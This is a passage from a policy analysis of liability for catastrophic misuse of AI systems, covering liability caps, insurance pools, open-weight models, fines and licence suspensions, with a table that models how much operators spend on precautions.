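Under one such presumption, if an operator's records showed that an attacker had received relevant answers, the law would assume that those answers contributed to the attack unless the operator proved otherwise. If the operator had kept no records, the law could make the same assumption about any customer who carried out an attack. Operators would then gain no advantage from failing to keep records, but they would have to store sensitive information about every scientist who used the system to avoid that assumption.

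A per-event cap is harder to apply to AI because a model, unlike a melted reactor, still works after it has been misused. Suppose somebody used the same stolen model in five attacks that each did $10 billion of harm. Under a $16 billion cap, victims could recover $16 billion in total if a court treated the attacks as one event, but all $50 billion if it treated them as five. The law would have to settle in advance how to count them. Counting each attack separately would give the operator a continuing reason to help the police find the stolen copy.

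Some capable systems would remain outside any American pool. A developer that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download cannot then check users, withdraw access or collect fees to pay for insurance. The Future of Life Institute's bill would make such a developer strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release. That liability might persuade a rich American company not to publish a dangerous model, but it would do little to deter a foreign developer with no assets in the United States.

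A foreign operator that sells access over the internet is easier to regulate, because the government could require insurance or a bond before it served American customers. Someone planning an attack could still use a downloaded model or open an account from another country. If members of the pool paid only for harm that investigators traced to their own systems, they would not have to pay for harm caused by outside systems. But the victims of that harm would then get nothing from the pool, and only public money could compensate them.

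### Keeping operators careful under a cap

Lawmakers who want a liability cap can give operators other reasons to take care. The table applies the earlier care model to a rich operator whose liability is capped at $16 billion and fully insured at a flat premium. Under unlimited liability without insurance, the figures were $78 million a year and 0.04%.

| Safeguard added to the cap | Yearly spending on precaution | Yearly chance of harm |
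|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% |
| The operator must pay the first $5 billion itself | $32 million | 0.4% |
| The cap disappears if it spends less than $30 million | $30 million | 0.45% |
| A disaster leads to a suspension that costs it $2.7 billion | $20 million | 0.74% |
| The $5 billion payment and the suspension together | $41 million | 0.26% |

A retained loss is the part of the damage that an operator must pay without help from an insurer or a pool. It is simple, and it gives the operator a reason to take any precaution that makes a disaster less likely, including those that no regulator has thought of. But the operator must have the money, so a $5 billion requirement would exclude a small research organisation, though it might be too small to matter to one of the largest technology companies. A law could set the retained loss as a share of each company's wealth, but companies would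 then have a reason to move assets out of the licensed business.

The second safeguard removes the cap when an operator is grossly negligent, meaning that its conduct fell far below a reasonable standard. The Price-Anderson Act has no such exception. In the table, gross negligence means spending less than $30 million, so the operator spends exactly that amount. A real court would look at conduct instead of spending, and lawyers would argue over it after every large disaster. Insurers often refuse to pay for deliberate wrongdoing, which could leave victims with less money in the worst cases. The law could prevent this by making the insurer pay victims first and then recover the money from the operator.

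Kierans and colleagues suggest that a liability cap could persuade AI developers to accept strict standards for documenting their safety work, which a federal body would certify. A developer that lost its certificate would lose the cap. This arrangement is more predictable than a trial about gross negligence, because the company would know whether the cap applied before any harm occurred. But it could also reward paperwork, as SB 3444 would, unless inspectors tested whether the documented safeguards worked.

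Fines can punish operators for a dangerous practice before anyone is hurt, as they do with the Energy Department's nuclear contractors. To deter the practice, a fine has to outweigh what the operator saves by it. If an operator saves $30 million a year by skipping precautions and inspectors catch it half the time, the fine must exceed $60 million. California's 2025 AI law caps penalties at $1 million per violation, as Schwarcz and Wolff note, and the Future of Life Institute's bill would cap most of its civil penalties at $5 million. Fines of that size might punish a failure to file a report, but they would not make a large developer pay for better security.

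Suspending an AI company's licence comes closest to imposing the kind of loss a utility suffers when its reactor melts down. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, so a 30-day suspension would have cost it about $2.7 billion in sales. It would have lost less than that in profit, because it would have saved some computing costs. The Senate draft that Stan describes would let the government block unsafe models, which might provide the power to suspend licences. A regulator could also suspend a licence after a theft or a failed inspection, without waiting for an attack.

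A suspension would also stop scientists from using the system for legitimate work, and the more they depended on it, the more reluctant a regulator would be to act. The operator might also need the revenue to pay victims or its share of the pool. Regulators could limit the damage by suspending only the most dangerous functions, or only access for new customers, until the operator had fixed the fault. A partial suspension would cost the operator less and deter it less, but a regulator would be more likely to use it.
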